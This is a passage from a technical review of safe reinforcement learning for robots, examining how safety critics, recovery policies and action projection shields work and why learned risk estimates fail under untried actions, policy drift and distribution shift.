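$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } \hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}}, \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

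The critic does not check the recovery action, so the agent may take an action that the critic would have rejected if the task policy had proposed it.

The recovery policy has two versions. The model-free version is a neural network trained to output, for each state, the action with the lowest risk estimate from the critic. The model-based version learns to predict the next state. At each step, it simulates several sequences of actions, 5 to 15 steps long depending on the task, and adds up the critic's risk estimates along each. It then executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total.

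Both versions depend on the same critic, so neither can correct a consistent error in it. The planner combines several estimates while the network relies on one, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect this makes the planner more robust to the critic's mistakes. The planner did much better than the network in the block tasks.

### Which action should the task policy learn from?

After a handover there are two actions to record, the one the task policy proposed and the one the recovery policy executed. Thananjeyan and colleagues store the executed action for the critic and the recovery policy, because both have to learn the effects of actions. In what they call relabelling, they store the proposed action for the task policy, together with the reward and next state that the recovery action produced.

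In the milk example, suppose that pushing at 3 and 4 centimetres per second has earned rewards of 3 and 4. The task policy then proposes pushing at 9, the recovery policy pulls the arm back instead, and the reward is 0. If this step is recorded as "pulled back, earned 0", the task policy has no data about proposing 9. Its value network may extrapolate from the slower pushes and predict a reward of about 9, so the policy keeps proposing the same push. If the step is recorded as "proposed 9, earned 0", the predicted reward falls and the policy switches to speeds that the shield allows.

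The relabelled record is wrong about physics, since a push at 9 does not pull the arm back. But it correctly describes the task policy's situation, in which the shield is part of the environment. The probability of reaching the next state becomes

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } a \text{ passes}, \\ P(s' \mid s,a_{\text{rec}}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the critic and the recovery policy stay fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and standard learning theory applies. In Recovery RL both keep changing, so older records describe what earlier versions of them did. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory for this case is unsettled. In practice, the agent rarely succeeded at the block task without relabelling.

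However, relabelling gives every rejected action in a given state the same value, because they all lead to the same recovery behaviour. Proposing a speed of 5 is valued no higher than proposing 9, even though 5 is almost acceptable. The task policy learns that these speeds bring low returns, but their values don't indicate that it should slow down, so it has to find an acceptable speed by sampling one.

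Projection has a similar problem, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Speeds of 5, 7 and 9 all become 4, so they all earn the same reward. They prove that an exact value function is flat across actions that project to the same point, so a policy that follows that function's gradient gets no signal to move back towards the allowed set. In their illustration with a simulated quadrotor, the policy settled on unsafe actions that would not have been the best safe action even after projection.

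The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction,

$$r - w\,\|a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}}\|^2.$$

With $w = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 for proposing 5 and 2.5 for proposing 9, so it shrinks gradually as the policy slows down. Krasowski and colleagues also found that training improved when they subtracted a penalty from the reward at each intervention. But the penalty changes what the policy optimises, and can lead the policy to avoid the shield's boundary even where the best route runs along it.

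Another option is to make the projection the last layer of the policy, so that training can account for its effect directly. The gradient through the projection is then zero, because changing the proposed action from 9 to 8 still gives an output of 4. Markgraf and colleagues found in their experiments that aliasing did more harm in this design than when the shield was treated as part of the environment. With suitable corrections, however, this design could match or beat the alternative.

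### How well did handing over work?

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks: two simple navigation tasks, two mazes, and two block-lifting tasks, one of which had a second arm moving in and out of the workspace. They did ten training runs with different random seeds on each task, and compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods and plain soft actor-critic. Every baseline that used a safety critic started with the same pre-trained critic as Recovery RL, so better pre-training could not explain any difference in their results.

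The main measure in the Recovery RL paper was the number of successes divided by the number of violations (with 1 added to each), a ratio that has weaknesses. On this measure, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. The earlier methods often completed the task about as many times but with far more violations. In the task with the moving arm, Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best alternative.

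Recovery RL was also tested on a da Vinci surgical robot, whose delicate, cable-driven arms are expensive to damage. The robot had to bring its instrument tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, using only overhead camera images. Over three seeds, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about 3 times that of the next best method. It also did better in a second robot task, where the instrument had to stay out of an invisible zone.

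These results are good evidence for Recovery RL as a whole, but weaker evidence for its rule of handing control to a recovery policy when the critic rejects an action. Of the five safe-learning baselines, only SQRL blocked actions. The others changed the reward or the training objective and then let the policy act freely. The robot experiments had two baselines, plain soft actor-critic and a Lagrangian method, and neither blocked actions. SQRL may also have been at a disadvantage in simulation. The Recovery RL supplement describes it as redrawing actions until one passes and mentions no fallback, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues take the least risky candidate when none passes. Thananjeyan and colleagues also tuned the discount and the risk threshold for Recovery RL first, then reused them for the baselines so that every method had the same critic. Those settings may suit Recovery RL best.

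In the block task, they also removed parts of the method one at a time. Performance was much worse when they didn't pre-train the critic and the recovery policy. Stopping updates to both during deployment hurt performance much less. Reducing the offline data from 20,000 transitions to 1,000 made little difference, but performance dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000. If the 1,000-transition set had the same share of violations as the full set, it contained only about 18 violating states.

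### Why did failures still happen?

Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. If it wasn't, the critic had failed to block a dangerous action, and if it was, the critic had rejected an action but the agent failed anyway. The two simple navigation tasks had almost no violations to classify.

| Task | Recovery active, model-free | Recovery active, model-based |
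|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen as images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block beside a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In most of the simulated tasks, missed alarms caused fewer failures than late alarms and bad recovery combined. The figures don't separate the last two, and Thananjeyan and colleagues note that a late alarm counts as a failure of recovery. Bad recovery could also be the critic's fault, because the recovery policy learns from the critic's estimates and can learn the wrong actions if those estimates are wrong.

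Their settings make late alarms likely in the maze. With a discount of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, even an exact critic would give only two steps' warning of a certain collision, because the risk estimate is 0.25 two steps away but only 0.125 three steps away. In the block task with model-based recovery, the discount was 0.85 and the threshold 0.35, which gives six steps' warning of a certain violation. Recovery was active in 98% of violations there too, so late alarms are a less convincing explanation, although six steps may still have been too few. They found that raising the discount further spread high risk estimates so far from the obstacles that safe states became hard to tell from unsafe ones.

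They suggest that if recovery is hard to learn, an alarm could summon a human supervisor instead. This would work only if the supervisor had enough time to react, and a two-step warning is probably too short.

The surgical robot showed the reverse pattern, with every recorded violation happening while the task policy was in control. Thananjeyan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the critic. A better recovery policy would not have prevented these collisions, because the shield had not switched to it. Three runs of one task can't show that real robots differ from simulated ones in general. But this is the only physical test in the table, so the simulated results are weak evidence that missed alarms are rare.

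### When the two policies work against each other

A recovery policy can keep a robot safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes a robot whose target lies directly behind an obstacle. The task policy drives the robot forward until it nears the obstacle, where the shield switches control to the recovery policy, which drives it back. Once the robot leaves the danger zone, the task policy drives it forward again, and this cycle can repeat indefinitely. The paper calls this the adversarial phenomenon, and in its experiments the cycle sometimes persisted even after both policies had finished learning. When the robot is between the obstacle and the target, both policies drive it toward the target, and the recovery policy speeds up the task.

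This method resembles Recovery RL but trains its parts in a different order. A random policy first explores, and the critic learns the risk of acting randomly. A recovery policy then learns to reach states and actions that this critic rates as safe. The task policy starts training only after that, with the same switching rule as in Recovery RL.

To reduce the conflict, they add a bonus to the task policy's reward,

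$$b(s,a) = \alpha\, f\big(\hat Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big)\, \langle a, a_{\text{rec}} \rangle.$$

The last factor is the dot product of the task action and the recovery action, which is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other. The function $f$ goes from near 0 when the estimated risk is low to near 1 when it is high, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The task policy therefore optimizes its ordinary reward when far from obstacles, but near them it gets more reward for moving as the recovery policy would. The bonus also gives the task policy a direction to learn from, which relabelling alone does not.

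Wang and colleagues tested the finished task policies with the shield switched off to see how safely they had learned to act. Policies trained without the bonus had an average cost, which counts time spent in unsafe states, of 8.0. Two versions of the bonus lowered this to 4.3 and 5.8, while reward fell by about 5%. A policy trained with no safety measures had a cost of 15.8. Training with the bonus alone made a policy safer over time, but keeping it safe throughout training still required the shield.

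The benefit during training was smaller. The ratio of average reward to average cost rose only from 2.56 to about 2.67, and one of the two versions did worse than no bonus on a second ratio, based on maximum values. The experiments covered one simulated navigation environment, and the only outside baseline was the unconstrained policy. The bonus made the task policy safer in these experiments, but Wang and colleagues did not count how often the robot got stuck, so it is unclear whether the bonus resolved the conflict that motivated it.

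They also tried a simpler design in which the critic estimates risk under the recovery policy itself. Training with this critic produced less reward and more cost than training with the random policy's critic. This may be because, when mapped, risk under the recovery policy was patchy, while risk under the random policy fell evenly with distance from an obstacle. A smooth estimate seems to have mattered more in this environment, even though a critic that assumes random future actions should in theory be too cautious for an agent with a recovery policy.

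### Projection onto a given rule

Projection interferes less with the task than a recovery policy does because it keeps as much of the proposed action as the limit allows. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses projection in RLPD-GX, a method that learns from both recorded and new data. A "Learner" proposes actions based on reward alone, and a "Guardian" projects each one onto the set of safe actions.

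That set comes from a rule $g(s,a)$, supplied in advance, which equals 1 if an action is permitted and 0 if it isn't. Cai and colleagues also assume that every state has at least one permitted action, so they don't need to handle the case where every action is rejected. They don't use a safety critic, so their results don't show what happens when a critic is wrong, but the results are still relevant to how an agent should learn when a shield restricts its actions.

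Their main proposal is to carry the restriction over into the value function for reward. An ordinary training target may include the value of an unsafe next action that the Guardian would never let through. A "guarded backup" instead averages only over permitted next actions:

$$y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{safe}}}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the Learner's policy with the forbidden actions removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to 1. (The full target has an additional term for the variety of the policy's actions.)

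For the theory they use a simpler version, which takes the best permitted next action instead of an average. They prove that this update is a contraction: applied to any two value functions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, it shrinks the largest difference between them to at most $\gamma$ times what it was. The rewards are the same for both, so they cancel. What remains is the difference between two maxima over the safe set $A_s$, and

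$$\Big|\max_{a \in A_s} Q_1 - \max_{a \in A_s} Q_2\Big| \le \max_{a \in A_s} |Q_1 - Q_2|.$$

Multiplying by the discount gives the result, so repeated updates converge to a single value function.

The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and it works for any fixed, non-empty set of permitted actions. It would therefore hold if a frozen safety critic chose the set, provided the critic always allowed at least one action. The proof guarantees that learning converges, but the resulting behaviour may be unsafe because the permitted set can include disastrous actions. It doesn't cover neural networks or the way the Learner's policy is updated.

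Cai and colleagues compared the Guardian with four alternatives in the Atari game Seaquest, including a classifier-based shield and a Lagrangian method. The median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps with the Guardian and 4,156 with the classifier shield, the next best. These numbers are hard to interpret because a Guardian that enforces a correct rule at every step should allow no violations. Either the rule misses some violations or the Guardian did not fully enforce it in the test.

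The paper's comparison across five games reports scores but not violations. The Guardian scored highest in every game. In Bank Heist, for example, it scored 1,346 and the classifier shield scored 937. But the comparison gives a Seaquest score of 3,062, while the paper's main results give 7,245 for the same method. It is also unclear how many training runs the figures are based on.

Another experiment kept the shield but replaced guarded backups with ordinary training targets. The agent's performance collapsed partway through training, but its time to first violation stayed about as long as with guarded backups. Blocking actions can therefore keep an agent within the rules even when its learning fails. The size of the effect is uncertain, because removing guarded backups in a separate test on six other games lowered scores by 13% to 33% without a comparable collapse.

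The method also updates its policy using value estimates for unsafe actions that the new data don't support. The Guardian stores only the executed action, so the new data never link a proposed unsafe action to its outcome. Yet the published algorithm updates the Learner's policy by sampling raw, unprojected actions and making those with high estimated values more likely. More generally, Markgraf and colleagues note that a value function trained only on safe actions learns nothing meaningful about unsafe ones. In the designs they analyse, the policy update avoids this problem by evaluating the projected action.

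If the Guardian replaces a push at 9 with a push at 4, Cai and colleagues record the result under 4. If the value network overestimates 9, the Learner keeps moving towards it, and no new experience corrects the error. Guarded backups keep the overestimate out of the training targets, but not out of the policy update. The older recordings may include unsafe pushes, but they were made without a Guardian, so they don't show what happens when the Learner proposes one now. The algorithm takes the lowest estimate from several value networks, which should reduce the overestimates.

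The guarded target also assumes a different shield from the one used when the robot acts. Suppose the Learner proposes 9 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Projection changes 9 to 4, so the robot pushes at 4 nine times out of ten. The guarded target instead removes 9 and gives all the probability to 2, so it evaluates a robot that always pushes at 2. The high game scores suggest that neither mismatch does serious damage in Atari, but Cai and colleagues did not test them separately. Relabelling would give the Learner real data about its rejected proposals, and computing the target from projected actions would make the target match what the robot does.

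## Why does the critic fail outside its training data?

A safety critic will score a push on the milk carton at 9 centimetres per second even if no recorded push exceeded 5. The score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from the slower pushes, and there is no way to tell from the score alone that it is a guess.

The critic's estimates can be wrong for actions that don't appear in its training data. Errors also spread from one estimate to another during training, the task policy reaches new states as it learns, and the environment can change.

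### Untried actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named the problem "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) and showed how badly it can affect critics that estimate reward. They trained an agent to control a simulated one-legged hopping robot, using only data from another agent. The algorithm, DDPG, trains a value network together with a policy that seeks the actions the network rates highest.

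Three experiments compared an agent that learned only from another agent's data with the agent that collected it. In the first, the data came from the collecting agent's whole training run of a million steps, with strong random noise in its actions to make the data varied. In the second, the data were a million steps from a fully trained expert. In the third, both agents learned side by side from the same data, but only one chose the actions. The agent that never acted did much worse in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit.

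The side-by-side test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet there was a large gap between them in every trial. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tried the action and the result corrected the estimate. The other agent did not act, so it had no way to correct its own overestimates.

These experiments are old, and the same paper offered a fix: keep the policy close to actions in the data. With that restriction, the offline agent matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every test. Safety critics have the same underlying problem, but their dangerous error is underestimating risk rather than overestimating reward. DDPG's training targets use the next action with the highest estimated value, which favours overestimates. A safety critic that takes its next action from the task policy has no such built-in bias, so its errors can go either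 way. If the next action instead comes from a recovery policy and is chosen to minimise estimated risk, the bias returns, this time towards underestimates.

The training data often lacks examples of states close to failure. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline with Limited Violation Data* (Xue, Yuan et al., 2026) describes robots whose operators stop recording just before a collision. The last recorded state counts as safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Xue and colleagues say existing methods often treat such states as safe, which leads to failures at deployment.

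A large dataset doesn't remove the problem either. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that training weights each situation by how often it occurs in the data. A network can therefore fit common situations well and still do poorly in ones that are rare in the data but that the current policy visits often.

### How an error reaches earlier states

Bootstrapping can make the critic wrong about actions that the data cover thoroughly. Suppose a robot takes three well-recorded steps, after which its policy would choose an untried action that makes it fall on the next step. With a discount of 0.7, the correct score is 0.7 for the untried action and 0.49, 0.34 and 0.24 for the three steps before it, from last to first. All four scores are above the shield's threshold of 0.1. But if the network gives the untried action a score of 0.05, training drives the other three towards 0.035, 0.025 and 0.017,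 and the shield allows all four actions.

A thousand more recordings of those three steps would not help, because the error comes from the guess about the untried action at the end. A few recordings of that action would correct all four scores. A shield therefore can't confirm that an estimate is sound by checking whether the data contain similar actions.

Fujimoto and colleagues derive this pattern for problems small enough to store in a table. If $\epsilon(s,a)$ is the error in a value estimate, then

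$$\epsilon(s,a) = \text{local error} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon(s',a')\big].$$

The critic's total error is the sum of a local error and the discounted error of whatever the policy does next. The local error reflects the difference between the true transition probabilities and those in the data. One can prove that in an environment without randomness, the total error is zero for every possible reward function if and only if the policy takes only actions that are in the data.

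The discount factor determines how far the critic's errors spread to earlier steps. At 0.7, an error shrinks by half within two steps, whereas at 0.99 it takes 69. A higher discount factor therefore gives earlier warnings but also carries errors further back.

### A policy that keeps changing

A critic may be accurate for the policy that was running when training ended but inaccurate a week later, because the policy keeps learning and changes which states the robot visits. Even a small change may make the critic inaccurate. In the side-by-side experiment, the two agents used the same algorithm and data, and Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the difference in behaviour between the agents' initial policies was enough to cause the performance gap.

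The shield also contributes to the drift. Ju and colleagues note that replacing actions takes the robot to different states than its policy alone would, and that many methods do not account for this when training the policy. A shield first used at deployment can therefore lead to situations that neither the policy's training nor the critic's covered.

If the critic keeps learning, drift can also make it forget earlier failures, because recent data from an improving policy are mostly safe steps. The Atari agents of Saunders and colleagues forgot failures in this way. Ju and colleagues guard against this forgetting by storing unsafe steps separately and drawing a fixed share of every training batch from them.

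### The same action with a different outcome

A change in the environment can make old data wrong rather than incomplete. If a floor has become slippery and the robot's sensors don't register it, the state and action look familiar but the outcome has changed. A check for unusual inputs would miss the change. Other changes, such as new lighting or clutter on a table, do alter the input.

Ju and colleagues trained a critic on flat ground to predict whether a simulated quadruped would stay up over a fixed number of future steps. They then tested it with stronger pushes, on flat and uneven ground. Predicting 25 steps ahead (half a second) worked best. Predicting 50 steps ahead tended to do worse, particularly as the pushes grew stronger. Ju and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and to excessive caution in the new conditions. A change of environment can therefore cause false alarms as well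 as missed dangers, and a shield that intervenes too much can itself reduce the robot's success rate.

The paper also describes how a shield can make an action worse. One version of its method uses the simulator's physics to work out which change to the action would improve safety. If the true physics differ, the correction may push the action in the wrong direction. A version that learned the effect of actions from recorded outcomes was less sensitive to this difference.

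### How the policy selects the critic's mistakes

The critic's errors could fall on any action, but a policy trained to maximize reward does not sample them evenly. Suppose that fast pushes earn more reward and are all dangerous, and that the critic correctly blocks most of them but wrongly allows those made from the left. Only the pushes from the left earn the extra reward, so learning makes them more frequent. The critic's errors on actions that earn little reward hardly matter, because the policy has little incentive to take those actions.

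Failures can reverse the incentive to push fast, since a broken carton ends the episode and the agent loses its remaining reward. But the policy learns this only by breaking cartons, and if one fast push in twenty breaks a carton, the extra reward from pushing fast may still outweigh the loss.

Average accuracy on a dataset gives little indication of this danger, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose that 2% of the actions a policy proposes would cause a failure, that the critic wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, and that the shield redraws after each rejection. If the critic misses a fraction $m$ of the bad actions, the share of executed actions that are bad is

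$$\frac{0.02\,m}{0.02\,m + 0.98 \times 0.9}.$$

| | Critic misses 5% of bad actions | Critic misses 40% of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all proposals | 90.1% | 89.4% |
| Bad actions among those executed | 0.11% | 0.90% |
| 100-step episodes with a failure | 11% | 59% |

Without a shield, 87% of episodes would fail. The two critics differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy because bad proposals are rare, yet failure is more than five times as common with one critic as with the other. The last row assumes that steps are independent, but dangerous steps probably cluster in practice, so fewer episodes would fail for the same number of bad actions.

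Even with the better critic, episodes fail more often when selection favors the bad actions it misses. At first, one proposal in a thousand is such an action. If those actions earn high reward and the policy comes to propose them ten times as often, about 68% of episodes fail, even though the critic scores every action as before. Under this replacement rule, rejecting more good actions makes failure more likely. If the original critic rejected half of the good actions instead of a tenth, 18% of episodes would fail instead of 11%, because each extra rejection gives the policy another chance to draw a bad action that passes.

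*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports a similar gap for whole policies. On every task, its procedure for certifying policies trained on fixed datasets wrongly certified an unsafe policy in fewer than 10% of all trials. But among certified policies, which are the only ones a user sees, the share that were unsafe ranged from 7% on one task to nearly 100% on tasks where fewer than 5% of trials produced a certificate. This happens because when almost no candidates are safe, most of the few that pass are certified by mistake.

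### How often offline policies exceed their limits

The standard benchmark for safe learning from fixed data shows how unreliable learned cost estimates can be. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu, Guo and colleagues collected over 75,000 trajectories across 38 simulated tasks. They trained each method with three cost limits and three random seeds, then averaged the resulting policies' costs relative to the limit. The collection, called DSRL, is still used, for example in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

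Of the 38 tasks, 29 involve robot control and navigation. Three methods that learn a value network for cost, CPQ, BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag, had average costs above the limit in 18, 22 and 24 of these tasks, respectively. BC-Safe, a simpler method, estimates no values and only imitates recorded trajectories that stayed within the limit. It exceeded the limit in 6 tasks, though it usually earned less reward.

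The value-based methods were also sometimes too cautious. CPQ incurred 12.5 times the permitted cost in one car task, but in the nine driving tasks it incurred almost no cost and earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues explain that underestimating cost makes the penalty for unsafe behaviour negligible, while overestimating it makes the policy too cautious. Most methods became safer with more data.

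These figures show what happens when a policy optimises against a learned estimate of cost. They are not failure rates for safety critics, because the policies ran without a shield. BC-Safe's success is consistent with the selection explanation, since imitation does not search for errors in an estimate. But BC-Safe also stays close to the data and trains only on safe trajectories, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the difference is due to selection.

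### Measured errors under distribution shift

Direct measurements of safety critics in unfamiliar conditions are scarce. The most useful are in *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026), which compares a critic trained with Srinivasan and colleagues' objective to a new critic that also estimates its own uncertainty. In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, or carry a nut to a peg. A real arm had to plug in a USB connector without touching protected parts of a circuit board. To create unfamiliar conditions, Shithil and Liu changed the appearance and arrangement of the simulated tasks. In the real task, they moved cables and added distracting objects.

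| Task and critic | Missed failures, familiar → shifted | False alarms, familiar → shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Block, SQRL-style | 23% → 39% | 7% → 29% |
| Block, with uncertainty | 8% → 27% | 6% → 12% |
| Nut, SQRL-style | 77% → 62% | 19% → 41% |
| Nut, with uncertainty | 34% → 52% | 17% → 17% |
| USB, SQRL-style | 42% → 49% | 19% → 35% |
| USB, with uncertainty | 18% → 43% | 14% → 9% |

The SQRL-style critic missed fewer failures in the shifted nut task, but only because it raised alarms more often overall. Its average accuracy over safe and unsafe trajectories was 49%, about chance. It was only 52% on familiar data, so not all of its errors come from distribution shift.

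The percentages are for whole trajectories, so they can't replace the 5% and 40% in the example above, which apply to single actions. Shithil and Liu were also testing their own method against a baseline, which could have been weak. But a weak baseline would not easily explain why their own critic missed more failures under shift than without it in all three tasks.

On the USB task, the critic's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points on familiar data and 9 on shifted data. It therefore stayed fairly well calibrated on average, even though the share of failures it missed more than doubled. Good calibration over a whole test set doesn't show that the critic catches the failures in it.

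*SAFECAST* (2026) reports a related problem in failure detectors for robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions. Developers set a detector's alarm threshold under one set of conditions, but the signals it relies on change when the images or wording differ, or when the policy moves from simulation to a real robot. Adding altered examples to training and calibration improved detection, but the detector may still fail under changes unlike those examples.

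### Which uncertainty signals an unfamiliar input?

A critic may estimate a risk of 0.3 because it has seen a robot cross the same patch of ice a thousand times and fall 300 times. It may also happen to output 0.3 when it has never seen ice. The uncertainty in the first case is called aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the environment, and more data will not reduce it. The uncertainty in the second case is called epistemic. It comes from a lack of data, so it signals an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

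The critic of Shithil and Liu separates the two by predicting a whole distribution for its training target. One output, $\nu$, represents the amount of evidence. If $\sigma^2$ is the average noise variance that the critic predicts, its epistemic uncertainty is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}.$$

Epistemic uncertainty has the same form as the uncertainty of an average, which shrinks as the number of measurements grows. The familiar ice has a large $\sigma^2$ but also a large $\nu$, so its epistemic uncertainty is small. In a test of this on the USB task, critics were trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 trajectories from one region of failures. Epistemic uncertainty on the same 50 held-out trajectories fell with each increase in training data.

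Another approach is to train several critics from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where the data determine the answer and differ where the critics extrapolate. Ju and colleagues found that this disagreement rose in unfamiliar conditions. In their example run, it peaked when predicted safety dropped sharply.

Both signals come from networks that can extrapolate badly. $\nu$ is a learned output, not an actual count, and several critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In the shifted USB task, Shithil and Liu found that their full critic missed 43% of failures, while a version that ignored uncertainty missed 46%. The full critic also had fewer false alarms, 9% against 36%. An additional reason to raise an alarm can't by itself reduce false alarms, so the two versions presumably differed in some other way, such as their thresholds, and the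 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate. Both signals can also miss a change that doesn't appear in the critic's input. If a slippery floor looks like a dry one, the input is familiar and neither signal should rise.

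## Does a pessimistic critic prevent these failures?

When a critic has to guess how risky an action is, a guess that is too high causes a false alarm, and one that is too low may let the robot break something. Researchers have tried raising these guesses, keeping them out of training, and counting unfamiliar situations as failures. These methods differ in what they cover. An unusually fast push on a carton in its usual place is an untried action in a familiar state. If the carton is in a part of the fridge that the robot has never reached into, the state is new, so every action in it is untried.

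### Raising the estimated risk of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a task policy on fixed data. It lowers the estimated reward of the actions that the policy favours and raises that of the recorded actions, so the policy has little to gain from actions missing from the data. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, reversed the sign of this correction to get a critic that overestimates risk. Training minimises

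$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(\hat Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big],$$

where $D$ is the stored data, $\pi$ the current policy and $y$ the ordinary training target. The first bracket raises the scores of actions that the policy would choose and lowers those of recorded actions. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

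If the critic keeps its scores in a table, the result of one update has a simple form. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be an action's share of the records in a state. Then

$$\hat Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$. If a push makes up 20% of the recorded actions in a state, its score rises by 0.25 when it makes up 30% of the policy's proposals and falls by 0.25 when it makes up 10%. For an action with no records, only a cap of 1 limits the increase.

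The average score over the policy's proposed actions is therefore too high, as intended, but the score of an individual action can be too low. This is a drawback for a shield, which judges each action separately. Both averages in the bracket also use only recorded states, so the correction covers untried actions in familiar states. The higher scores may or may not carry over to new states.

The shield draws up to 100 actions from the policy and, like SQRL's, falls back on the least risky one if none passes. Its threshold changes during training:

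$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(\chi - \hat V\big).$$

Here $\chi$ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and $\hat V$ is the failure rate in the previous batch of episodes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and $\hat V = 0.01$, the threshold is $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$.

This threshold is extremely strict. Episodes last 500 steps, and a failure that is certain to happen on the last step scores $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$ at the start, about 33 times the threshold. Even a policy that meets its target would have trouble passing. If it fails in 1% of episodes, at times spread evenly over the 500 steps, its exact score at the start is about 0.002, ten times the threshold. A neural network is also unlikely to be accurate to the fourth decimal place.

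Once the recent failure rate exceeds $\chi$, the threshold becomes negative. One failure in a batch of 20 episodes gives a rate of 0.05 and a threshold of −0.0002. Probabilities can't be negative, so an accurate critic would reject every action, and the shield would take the least risky candidate at every step until the failure rate came down.

It is unclear how much the threshold matters in practice. In the pseudocode, the agent executes the first action that passes, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues also write that they run the loop 100 times and choose the lowest-scoring action among those that pass. Under the second rule, the agent takes the lowest-scoring candidate whether or not any pass, so the threshold never changes the choice. Picking the lowest of 100 scores also favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, and the correction does not prevent this.

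### The failure bound

Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the critic a second time, to restrain the policy itself. Each update has to keep the estimated failure rate within $\chi$ and may change the policy's action probabilities only slightly. They prove that, with high probability, the new policy's failure probability then satisfies

$$V_{\text{new}} \le \chi + \zeta + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C \sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

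The sampling error $\zeta$ shrinks as the agent collects more episodes. The limit on policy change, $\delta$, is measured in KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The cost advantage of an action is its risk minus the average risk under the old policy in the same state, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the cost advantage. It is subtracted because an update that is acceptable by a pessimistic critic's estimate is safer than that estimate implies.

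The term with $\epsilon_C$ covers the effect of changing the policy. With the published settings, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.0001}\,\epsilon_C \approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon_C.$$

If an update raises the risk by one percentage point in a single state, this term can be 14, which is useless as a bound on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. Unless $\Delta$ offsets this term, the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0007.

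Overestimation can offset the term if $\Delta$ is at least 14 times $\epsilon_C$. For an $\epsilon_C$ of 0.01, an overestimate of 0.14 is enough. But Bharadhwaj and colleagues cannot know $\epsilon_C$ before the update, so they calculate how strong the correction must be from the worst case, $\epsilon_C = 2$, which requires an overestimate of 28. Since risk scores lie between 0 and 1, the critic cannot overestimate an advantage by more than 2, so no choice of $\alpha$ can provide the worst-case guarantee at these settings.

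The proof also assumes that every executed action scored below the threshold. The shield breaks this assumption whenever it falls back on the least risky candidate, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the guarantee fail early in training. Another theorem states that total failures grow only with the square root of the number of steps if $\chi$ shrinks over time. Its proof needs the same offset from $\Delta$.

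### Results with the conservative critic

The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments with four random seeds. In two of them, a point-like agent or a car had to cross a maze with traps. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, either without toppling it or without leaving a marked area. In the fifth, a quadruped had to walk without falling. The conservative critic reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task reward.

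The baselines were an unconstrained algorithm, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, a method that limits expected cost in every update, and a shield based on 20 ordinary critics. The last two also eventually came close to zero failures, but the conservative critic did so much sooner. SQRL, which appeared at about the same time, was not in the comparison.

Failures continued even when the permitted probability of failure was zero. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit only after about 500 episodes, a delay that Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to the critic's errors early in training. Raising the critic's scores does not help much at that stage, because the shield has to distinguish worse actions from better ones.

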